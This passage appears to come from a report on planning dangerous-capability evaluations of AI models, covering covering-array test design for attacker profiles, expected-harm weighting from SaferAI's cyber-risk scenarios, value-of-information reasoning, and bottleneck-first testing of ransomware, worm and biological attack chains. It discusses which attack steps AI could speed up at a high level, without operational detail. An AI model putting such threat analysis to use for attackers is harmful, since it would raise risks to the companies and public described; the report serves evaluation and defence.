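There are 25 choices of *a* and *b*, and any two of the six values determine both. Suppose the evaluator wants a profile with P3 and F1, which are 2 and 0 in the new numbering. Then *a* + *b* = 2 and *a* + 3*b* = 0 modulo 5, so *a* must be 3 and *b* must be 4. This gives the profile S4, P3, C2, F1, T5. Its infrastructure value is 4, which would be a fifth tier, but infrastructure has only four, so the evaluator can use any of them. As Colbourn notes, reducing the number of tiers in an attribute never requires more tests.

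For triples, the method uses a third number and quadratic expressions. In general, by Bush's theorem, as restated in *On Construction of a Class of Orthogonal Arrays* (2012), the method handles one more attribute than there are tiers if the number of tiers is a prime or a power of a prime. Five tiers therefore allow six attributes, which is how many Zhang has. A seventh five-tier attribute would raise the minimum for pairs above 25.

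| Attributes combined | Fewest profiles | Share of all 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 1% |
| 4 | 625 | 5% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25% |
| 6 | 12,500 | 100% |

This is a lucky case, since there is no general method for finding the smallest array. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, needed about 12,284 hours of computing to show that 18 is the minimum number of tests that includes every triple of settings for 17 on-off parameters. Evaluators rarely need the exact minimum, though. NIST offers a free program that generates arrays for parameters with different numbers of tiers, and its *Covering Array Library* (2016) has ready-made arrays for parameters that all have the same number. About a dozen profiles are enough to include every pair of the merged settings above.

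### How many attributes matter at once

Covering pairs is useful only if dangerous results depend on one or two attributes at a time. There is good evidence that most software failures depend on only a few parameters. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of failures depended on a single parameter value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. No failure in the systems they studied depended on more than six. But they warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and they consider it insufficient for critical software.

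The assumption looks weaker for attackers. A typical bug appears whenever two or three conditions hold, whatever the other settings are. But an attack can fail because any one resource is missing, so its success may depend on all six attributes together. For Zhang's radicalized researcher, the choice of test depends on at least four: domain knowledge, organization, money and time. Even the 125-profile array may miss a particular combination of four, because it includes only one in five of the possible combinations for any four five-tier attributes. The 25-profile array includes only one in five for any three.

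A missing resource can also hide the effect of the others. In the 25 profiles above, only one combines an organization of thirty to a hundred people (C4) with a budget of more than $10 million (F5), and that profile allows less than a day (T1). If the model doesn't help them, the likely reason is the deadline, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about that combination even though the set formally covers it. Fixing this would take another test with more time.

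There is no large record of AI-assisted attacks from which to count how many attributes usually matter. Evaluators could get some evidence by running automated tests of all 125 profiles on an older model and checking how well the results for pairs predict the results for triples. Kuhn and colleagues suggest a similar way to decide when to stop. If tests of all pairs find no failures, it may be reasonable to test triples, and to stop there if those find none either. That is a sensible way to spend computing time, but I would be wary of basing a rule-out on it.

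### Impossible and rare profiles in the array

The standard method assumes that parameters are independent, but *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) points out that in real programs they usually constrain one another. Attackers' attributes do too, since money buys facilities and large organizations have budgets. An array that includes every pair therefore includes impossible pairs. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the method above produces a group of twelve to thirty masters of their field who have large-scale facilities and less than $1,000 (S2, P5, C3, I4, F1, T4).

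Deleting that profile would be a mistake, because no other profile combines P5 with C3. In a software example from Kuhn and colleagues, deleting the tests that paired Internet Explorer with operating systems that can't run it would also have removed the only test of Linux with a newer network protocol.

The evaluator can repair this profile without adding another. In five profiles, the infrastructure tier was a free choice. If the evaluator sets it to I4 in all of these except the one with F1, those four profiles restore every useful pair with I4, and the impossible group's tier can then be lowered to I1.

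Excluding the combination of C5 and F1 raises the minimum from 25 profiles to 26. Suppose 25 were still enough. Each of the five organization tiers has to appear with all five skill tiers, so each would appear exactly five times. C1 to C4 each also have to appear with all five money tiers, so each would appear with F1 exactly once. Because C5 can't appear with F1, F1 would be in only four profiles, too few to cover all five skill tiers. A set of 26 is enough because the evaluator can replace the impossible profile with two copies, one that gives the institution more money and one that gives the poor attacker a smaller organization.

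Constraints can also lower the number of tests. In the browser example, the NIST program needed nine tests instead of ten when given the combinations to avoid. Finding the smallest array under constraints is still a research problem. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) studies it for arrays that cover pairs of values.

An array also gives rare attackers as many tests as common ones. Each money tier appears five times in the original 25 profiles, so the evaluator would run 60% of the tests on budgets above $50,000, though almost none of the terrorist plots behind Zhang's money tiers had that much money. This could still be the right choice, because a rich group may do far more damage, but an array doesn't account for likelihood or harm.

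### Choosing a few personas instead

Many evaluators would rather pick a few vivid personas, such as the radicalized researcher and the criminal group. Personas are coherent and easy to explain to participants, and they need much less expert time. If each profile needed as many expert hours as the virology example, 25 profiles would take 850 hours.

The disadvantage is that nobody sees what the personas leave out. Kuhn and colleagues found that software testers do the same thing: they write typical scenarios and usually miss unusual combinations. Zhang's two profiles have no tiers in common, so together they include 30 of the 350 pairs (9%) and 40 of the 2,250 triples (2%). Neither combines the researcher's knowledge of biology (P3) with the group's ability to build tools around a model (S3), although a biologist who can program is a plausible attacker.

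An evaluator who uses personas can still list the combinations they miss. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to measure the combinations that any set of tests includes, however the testers chose it. The evaluator could use personas for the tests that need experts and automated tests for the missing pairs. If there isn't time to test all the missing pairs, the evaluator could test only some of them. *Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) studies arrays that deliberately omit some combinations to reduce the number of tests. Ten well-chosen profiles include 150 of the 350 pairs, or 43%.

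### Six profiles in one test

Suppose the evaluator is worried about a lone biologist with graduate training, access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The biologist might either use a model only through its ordinary interface or know how to run a copy, and might spend anywhere from a week to more than six months on the plan. That makes six profiles, which combine S1 or S2 with T3, T4 or T5 and all include P3, C1, I2 and F1. Zhang's radicalized researcher is one of them.

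For a hosted model, one test can represent all six profiles. Several doctoral-level biologists each work alone on a planning task for ten working days, using the ordinary interface, software that a university laboratory would have, and up to $1,000 of computing. The evaluator records which profiles were merged next to the result.

| Merged tiers | What the test uses | What the merger loses |
|---|---|---|
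| S1 and S2 | The ordinary interface, with safeguards on | Little while the weights stay private; if they leak, an S2 attacker could run a copy without the developer's filters |
| T3, T4 and T5 | Ten working days | Time to learn more, recover from failed attempts and wait for a good opportunity |

If the biologists succeed with the model's help, the result probably applies to all six profiles, since extra months would not make the plan harder. If they fail, the result applies only to the two profiles with a time horizon of a week to a month, and the evaluator lists the other four as untested.

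## Weighting tests by expected harm

The risk-weighted strategy divides test effort in proportion to expected harm, summed over actors and scenarios. If ransomware accounts for half of the estimated harm, it gets half of the effort. A covering array instead includes every tier of attacker in the test plan, however rare the attacker or small the damage.

For each scenario, the evaluator multiplies four estimates:

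expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The evaluator estimates expected harm twice, once for attackers without the model and once for attackers with it. The difference is the harm the model adds, and each test should be weighted by it. Weighting by total harm would direct most of the testing effort to crimes that already cause a lot of harm, including those the model barely helps with.

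A model could increase the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success, or the damage from each success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates these factors separately to distinguish the model's effect on each.

### One ransomware scenario

In December 2025 the same group, at the nonprofit SaferAI, applied the method to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show their full working for one scenario. A criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. These are the estimates for attackers who get no useful help from AI:

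| Factor | Most likely value | Plausible range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 groups | 1 to 40 | Counts of ransomware gangs, narrowed by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time per attack, known successes and the income a group needs |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 20% to 90% for the most uncertain step | Nine steps multiplied together, each estimated from security surveys and judgment |
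| Damage per success | $815,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 in ransom; $300,000 to $1.5 million in recovery costs | Surveys of victims and records of ransom payments |

With damage rounded to $0.8 million, the product is about $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues base their estimate of ten groups on a series of assumptions. They start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers, and assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remaining groups both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups still left get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten.

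The number of attempts is harder to estimate because criminals rarely publicize their failures. The estimate is 150 attempts a year based on staff time, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group together. Murray and colleagues choose 200, giving most weight to staff time. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. Using the table's 6.4% instead would raise the 350 estimate to about 550, which is above the plausible range. So the factors are less independent than the formula implies.

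Comparing the estimates with global ransom payments is more reassuring. The estimates imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year. If every affiliate earned at the same rate, the total would be around $600 million, compared with a reported global total of $813 million for 2024.

### Choosing nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues considered describing attacks by actor, target, method, intent and level of defense. They kept actor, target and method (which they call the vector) because the target largely determines the defenses and because the actor and method together determine the intent. They took actors from RAND's OC1 to OC5 scale and sorted the US and UK lists of critical sectors into four groups of targets. For methods, they started from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and revised its categories with security experts, since a label such as "phishing"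 describes only one step of an attack.

They then combined actors with targets, and those pairs with methods. They favored attacks that were common in the past, and removed unrealistic combinations, near duplicates and scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Nine scenarios remained. The last column shows how the estimated harm changed when attackers had the best AI of October 2025.

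| Actor | Scenario | Estimated harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect a smaller company's invoice payments | Higher, with the largest relative increase |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal login details and sell them | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading a company's servers with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Higher |
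| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a multi-state electricity utility | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The increase in seven of the table's nine scenarios doesn't mean that AI helps with seven-ninths of all cyberattacks, because the researchers had already filtered out scenarios where they expected little uplift. They also excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. That is accurate for attackers without AI, but a model that made such attacks realistic would be especially worrying.

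### Human and simulated experts

The estimates with AI depend on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

One study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the discussion. The ransomware scenario alone had ten factors with five difficulty levels each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range. Over two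 rounds, each expert had to provide 400 numbers, plus written reasons. The process takes weeks or months, so an evaluator with a 20-day window would have to finish it before the model arrives.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Others replied that the main barrier isn't technical, since the ransomware organization LockBit had asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Experts should arguably have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. Some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average (the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8). One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

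The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the probabilities and quantities compounds these differences, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large.

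### What the estimates showed

The simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario show how small gains add up:

| Estimate | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
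| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and disabling recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Each value in the middle column is close to its baseline. But if the other steps and the damage per success stay the same, multiplying the column's values together roughly doubles the expected harm, and doing the same with the last column more than quadruples it. Multiplying the most likely values is a shortcut that ignores the uncertainty around them, so Murray and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations instead. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the results for total harm fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold range.

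Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. In some scenarios, most of the change came from additional attackers, while in others it came from a higher chance of success or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. The simulated experts mentioned the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure as limits on the number of attempts.

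The two decreases are probably less meaningful than they look. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average by itself. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40. The study's distribution for quantities gives a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. If an estimator changes the minimum to 8 and the maximum to 12, the mean falls to 10 and expected harm drops by about a quarter, even though the most likely number of attackers is still 10.

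The model scores are also old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, and the BountyBench score came from an even older OpenAI model, which solved 12.5%. The study probably understated what AI could do even in October 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can still help with relative comparisons, such as setting priorities. A risk-weighted test plan mainly needs relative comparisons, but I would not rely on this ranking yet. Only one scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts, and the gap between them was large. If that gap varies between scenarios, human experts might rank the nine scenarios differently.

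### A larger risk that is not on the list

None of the nine scenarios is a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Yet two worms released in 2017 were among the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion.

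Halstead and Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, asked how much the risk would grow if AI gave many more people the hardest ingredient, which they call an elite exploit. This is attack code that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gains high-privilege control of a machine and works on widely used software. In their scenario, a study finds that AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop one in three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the model and it has no safeguards.

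Their risk model combines attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm and the likely damage. It implies that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which is 10 to 100 times the entire baseline for SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The two studies use different methods and assumptions, so the ratio is very rough. Even so, a plan weighted by SaferAI's nine scenarios would include no testing for what may be one of the largest cyber risks.

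These estimates are also out of date. Only 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters answered each wave of the survey, between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos then proved much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative, and find it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach the 25% level.

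### Why the largest risk may not need the first test

A test is useful only if its result might change what the developer does, so even perfect estimates of harm would not be enough to choose which test to run. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability with probability *p*. If it does, and the developer adds no safeguard, the loss will be *L*. A safeguard costs *C*, which is less than *L*, and prevents the loss completely.

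Without a test, the developer can accept an expected loss of *pL* or pay *C* for the safeguard. The better choice costs min(*pL*, *C*). With a perfect test, the developer pays *C* only if the capability is there, which costs *pC* on average. The value of the test is the difference:

value of a perfect test = min(*pL*, *C*) − *pC*

The table uses *L* = 100 and *C* = 10. Its last column is for a test that never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of dangerous models.

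| Probability of danger | Expected harm without a safeguard | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | No safeguard | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 10 | Either, since both cost 10 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 60 | Safeguard | 4 | 0 |

A perfect test for the danger with a probability of 60% is worth less than half as much as one for the danger at 10%. At 60%, the safeguard is warranted without any testing, so a test can at most save the developer money by showing that the safeguard is unnecessary. A risk-weighted plan would still give the 60% danger six times the effort, because its expected harm is six times as high.

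The imperfect test can't change the decision. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger falls from 60% to 31%, which is still above *C*/*L* (10% here), the level above which the safeguard is worth its cost. The developer would therefore add the safeguard anyway. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, apply the same rule to research on terrorist attacks: information that cannot change a decision has no value, even if it improves the predictions.

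In general, the value of a perfect test rises with *p* until *p* reaches *C*/*L*, and then falls. It is always less than *C*, because the test can never save more than the cost of the safeguard. An evaluator therefore needs to know how harmful an attack would be, what the developer would do about the danger, and what that would cost.

For a very large harm, with *L* at 10,000 and *C* and *p* still at 10 and 2%, a perfect test is worth 9.8. The test that misses 30% of dangerous models is worth nothing, because even a 0.6% chance of such a loss justifies the safeguard. A test would have to miss fewer than about 5% of dangerous models to be worth running. A quick test that can't support a rule-out may therefore waste scarce expert hours when the harm is catastrophic.

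The calculation leaves out some benefits of testing. Even when a model is almost certainly dangerous, a test may show how strong its safeguards need to be, and the result may also inform decisions about the next model. An evaluator can include these benefits by naming each additional decision and estimating how much a better choice would save.

### Benchmark scores are weak evidence of harm

The weakest part of the SaferAI estimates is the step from benchmark scores to real attacks. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not measures of risk. Experts still have to judge what each score implies, and for some factors the benchmark has little to do with the task. Murray and colleagues linked success in ransom negotiations to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography,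 which is relevant to encrypting the victim's files. Many of the experts found it hard to generalize from those puzzles to bargaining with a company. Neither benchmark measures social engineering, although the largest relative increase was in the phishing scenario.

Converting a model's score into a difficulty level loses more information. OpenAI's model found five of BountyBench's 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. Since the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the model as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. It had found only two of those 14, but it had also found three much harder ones, which would matter to an attacker who needs just one difficult flaw.

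Murray and colleagues agree that uplift trials would be better evidence where they are possible. But nobody can run a realistic trial with an OC5 intelligence agency or on a model that doesn't exist yet. Halstead and Righetti offer a partial solution by starting from the result of an imagined uplift trial, so experts don't have to guess how a puzzle score translates into an attacker's abilities. An evaluator could run a similar trial and use the existing estimate of harm. The experts would still have to judge how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

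### Asking experts for the total

An evaluator could skip the four factors, show experts everything known about a model and ask how much annual damage they expect. Experts can take into account that more people commit a crime when it becomes more profitable, and that victims spend more on defense when losses mount. A product of independent factors misses both effects. Experts can also use evidence beyond benchmarks, which are a small part of what is known about a model by the time it is ready for release.

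The disadvantage of asking directly for a total is that two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Estimating each factor separately shows where they disagree. Halstead and Righetti used both methods. When they asked directly about overall risk, the answers implied a three- to fivefold increase, and the estimates from experts, forecasters and the researchers' own model broadly agreed on the order of magnitude. Estimates varied much more on how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The agreement on the total is only mildly reassuring, because there were few respondents and all of them had read an earlier version of the report.

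An estimate of total harm may also show that cybercrime deserves more attention than some other danger without showing which ability to test. Estimating the factors separately can show that if one of them accounts for most of the uncertainty, but in SaferAI's scenarios all four contributed about equally. A sensible compromise is to use direct estimates to check the totals and separate factors to design the tests.

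### Attackers with no track record

Ransomware groups leave a record of victims, payments and court cases, but most of the attackers that worry evaluators have left no such record. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls the historical record for extremely rare or never-observed terrorist attacks "essentially nonexistent".

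If an attack has never happened, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor doesn't give a useful estimate. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. An evaluator would have to guess the number of AI-assisted attempts without a baseline.

Damage is also hard to estimate, because a few catastrophes may account for most of the expected harm, and experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues suggest modeling the extreme cases separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, rather than the average.

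A wide range honestly reflects experts' uncertainty, and it is sometimes precise enough to choose between tests. Suppose *L* is 1,000, *C* is 10, and experts can only put the probability of danger between 0.1% and 5%. Expected harm varies by a factor of 50 across that range, while the value of a perfect test varies by a factor of about 10, from 1 to 9.9. If a competing test is worth 0.5, the evaluator can choose between them without a more precise probability. If it is worth 5, the estimates don't show which test is more valuable, and the evaluator should say so.

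### Attackers who respond

Attackers, unlike storms, may change their plans in response to a risk assessment. The US Department of Homeland Security ran into this problem after it began ranking terrorism risks with a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. The National Research Council committee supported thinking about risk in these three parts, but concluded that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. The parts depend on one another, because an intelligent attacker looks for targets that are both vulnerable and valuable, and changes plans when a defender protects those targets.

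Brown and Cox show how a ranking of attacks can become wrong once an attacker knows it. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker picks the third, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen.

Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, since attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of working, plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on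 average. Protecting only against B, which would look best if the attacker couldn't find this out, saves 540,000.

Past data can also mislead an evaluator who puts different attackers in one group. Brown and Cox imagine these records:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
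| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups. A looks like the bigger weakness in the combined figures only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. If the defender blocks A and attackers move to B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. A test plan that merges attackers of different skill could also misjudge which weakness is bigger.

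Attackers respond less to AI tests than to the safeguards that follow. If tests lead a developer to block help with ransomware, criminals may use the model for a kind of fraud that nobody tested for and no safeguard blocks. SaferAI's estimates don't include such reactions or any improvement in victims' defenses.

One reply is to model the attacker's choices explicitly. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) do this for bioterrorism in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, assuming the attacker can observe the defender's weaknesses. This also requires assumptions about what attackers want and know, which may be as hard to support as the original probabilities. Brown and Cox prefer to list the probabilities that are plausible given what attackers might learn, then choose the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

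An evaluator can do a simple version of this by recalculating the weights as if the highest-ranked attacks were blocked, and reserving some tests for the attacks that then rank highest. How many tests to reserve depends on how easily attackers can switch. A ransomware group already has most of what it needs to steal data without encrypting it, and some groups have made that change. Zhang's radicalized microbiologist would find it much harder to switch to attacking power grids.

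## Testing first the steps that hold attackers back

Rough estimates of harm can help an evaluator choose a scenario, as Google DeepMind suggests in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Within that scenario, the bottleneck-first strategy is to start by testing the steps that currently stop an attacker from succeeding. An attacker has to complete every step, so help with one they could already manage barely changes the danger.

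### A chain of three steps

The evaluator breaks the path to harm into steps, each ending in something an observer could check, such as a working program or a living cell culture. For each actor profile, the evaluator estimates the chance of completing each step with the tools available today, assuming the actor has completed the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

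The table shows an invented example with two actors.

| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without the model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Novice, if the model makes step 1 certain | 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Novice, if the model raises step 2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Expert without the model | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Expert, if the model makes step 2 certain | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 47.5% |

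Even with a model that gets a perfect score on a test of step 1, the novice would still fail 98% of the time. Much weaker help with step 2 would make the novice ten times as likely to succeed. The expert is already good at step 2, so even perfect help there would raise the expert's chance of success by only a quarter.

If an actor has a chance *p* of completing a step, perfect help with that step multiplies the overall chance by 1/*p*. For the novice, the largest possible gains are 2-fold at step 1, 20-fold at step 2 and 2.5-fold at step 3. For the expert, they are 1.05-fold, 1.25-fold and 2-fold. An evaluator would therefore test step 2 first for the novice and step 3 first for the expert.

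But 1/*p* is only an upper limit. Suppose the novice fails at step 2 because no supplier will sell them a controlled material. A model that explains the chemistry perfectly may not change that. So the evaluator also has to estimate how much a model could plausibly help with each step, and test first the steps where the plausible gain is large and the actual gain is uncertain.

The evaluator should also decide whether *p* is the chance of success per attempt or over the whole period the attacker has. A novice with a 5% chance per attempt who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and Step 2 would no longer be the bottleneck. If each attempt takes a month or risks arrest, 5% is closer to the right number.

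To test step 2, the evaluator gives participants the finished result of step 1. Otherwise half the novices would never reach step 2, and the test would mix failures at step 1 with failures at step 2.

### Which abilities count as critical

Irregular, a company formerly called Pattern Labs, builds tests for governments and AI developers. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends starting with the few abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, even if the evaluator wants to cover everything eventually. These usually belong to one of three classes:

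- **Bottlenecks**, which hold up much of the work an attacker has to do.
- **The hardest work**, which few attackers can do at all.
- **Skills that allow scaling**, which let an attacker do much more of something they can already do.

A step can be a bottleneck because it takes a long time, requires rare skill, or has to be repeated many times. Researching a company's staff and systems may take weeks but not much skill. Writing code to exploit an obscure flaw may take a specialist one day and be impossible for everyone else. Most criminals can write one convincing phishing email, but few can write a different one for each of 10,000 employees.

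The same ability can be critical for one actor and irrelevant for another. In their insider example, Gekker and colleagues also leave out general programming skill, because a software developer already has it. For what remains, they suggest a threshold that the model's code must spread through the network with a high probability of escaping standard security software, since code that basic defenses would catch is unlikely to do much damage. They also want experts to agree on the threshold before the test, because a dispute is much more harmful once the result is known.

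The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry group of AI developers, also suggests looking for bottlenecks. It warns that they can occur at any stage of an attack, so an evaluator has to examine the whole chain before deciding which part to test.

### Where the work goes in a cyberattack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tried to find the bottlenecks from evidence. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had cataloged. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

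- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system with traffic
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website
- zero-day attacks, which exploit previously unknown flaws
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

Ten of Google's offensive security experts then assessed 13 major attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach, with each expert working on two. For every phase of an attack, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the work into dollars using a $500,000 salary, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

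| Phase | What the attacker does | Bottleneck in how many of 13 attacks | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious code or other tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6% |
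| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |

The last row depends heavily on one case. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%.

A threshold of 10% is also fairly low, because the average share across seven phases is 14%. A bottleneck in cost differs from a bottleneck in the chance of success. Costs add up, so if a model made weaponization free, an average attack would cost 36% less and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. In the invented chain, however, removing the novice's bottleneck made success up to 20 times as likely. The experts estimated the work of someone who can complete every phase, so their answers are useful for a skilled actor profile but don't show where a novice would get stuck.

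Rodriguez and colleagues then took 50 challenges from Pattern Labs' private library, each testing at least one bottleneck skill. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn.

The model's success rate was 40% for operational security (which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% for developing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Most existing tests concentrated on exploitation, where this model was weakest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators had neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access after a break-in), where AI showed significant potential. The researchers suggest that the operational security challenges needed fewer long sequences of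 exact commands, which may explain part of the difference in success rates.

#### What newer models can do

The score of 11 out of 50 is now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because it made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations on an approach that didn't work. By July 2025, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which also used Pattern Labs' tests, had reported that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach.

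Google DeepMind later used a benchmark of eight challenges from this work, covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a later model crossed the company's early-warning line for cyber uplift but did not reach the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result, according to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas.

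Exploitation was Gemini 2.0 Flash's worst skill, but since Anthropic's Claude Mythos, an evaluator can no longer assume that it will hold attackers back.

### Two studies of novices in biology

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that getting information is only an early step toward a biological attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so the researchers recommended studying the whole chain of steps. At the time, they knew of no experiment that linked better information to success at the later steps.

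Two papers from 2026 cover different parts of the chain. Both tested novices who had mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

#### On a computer

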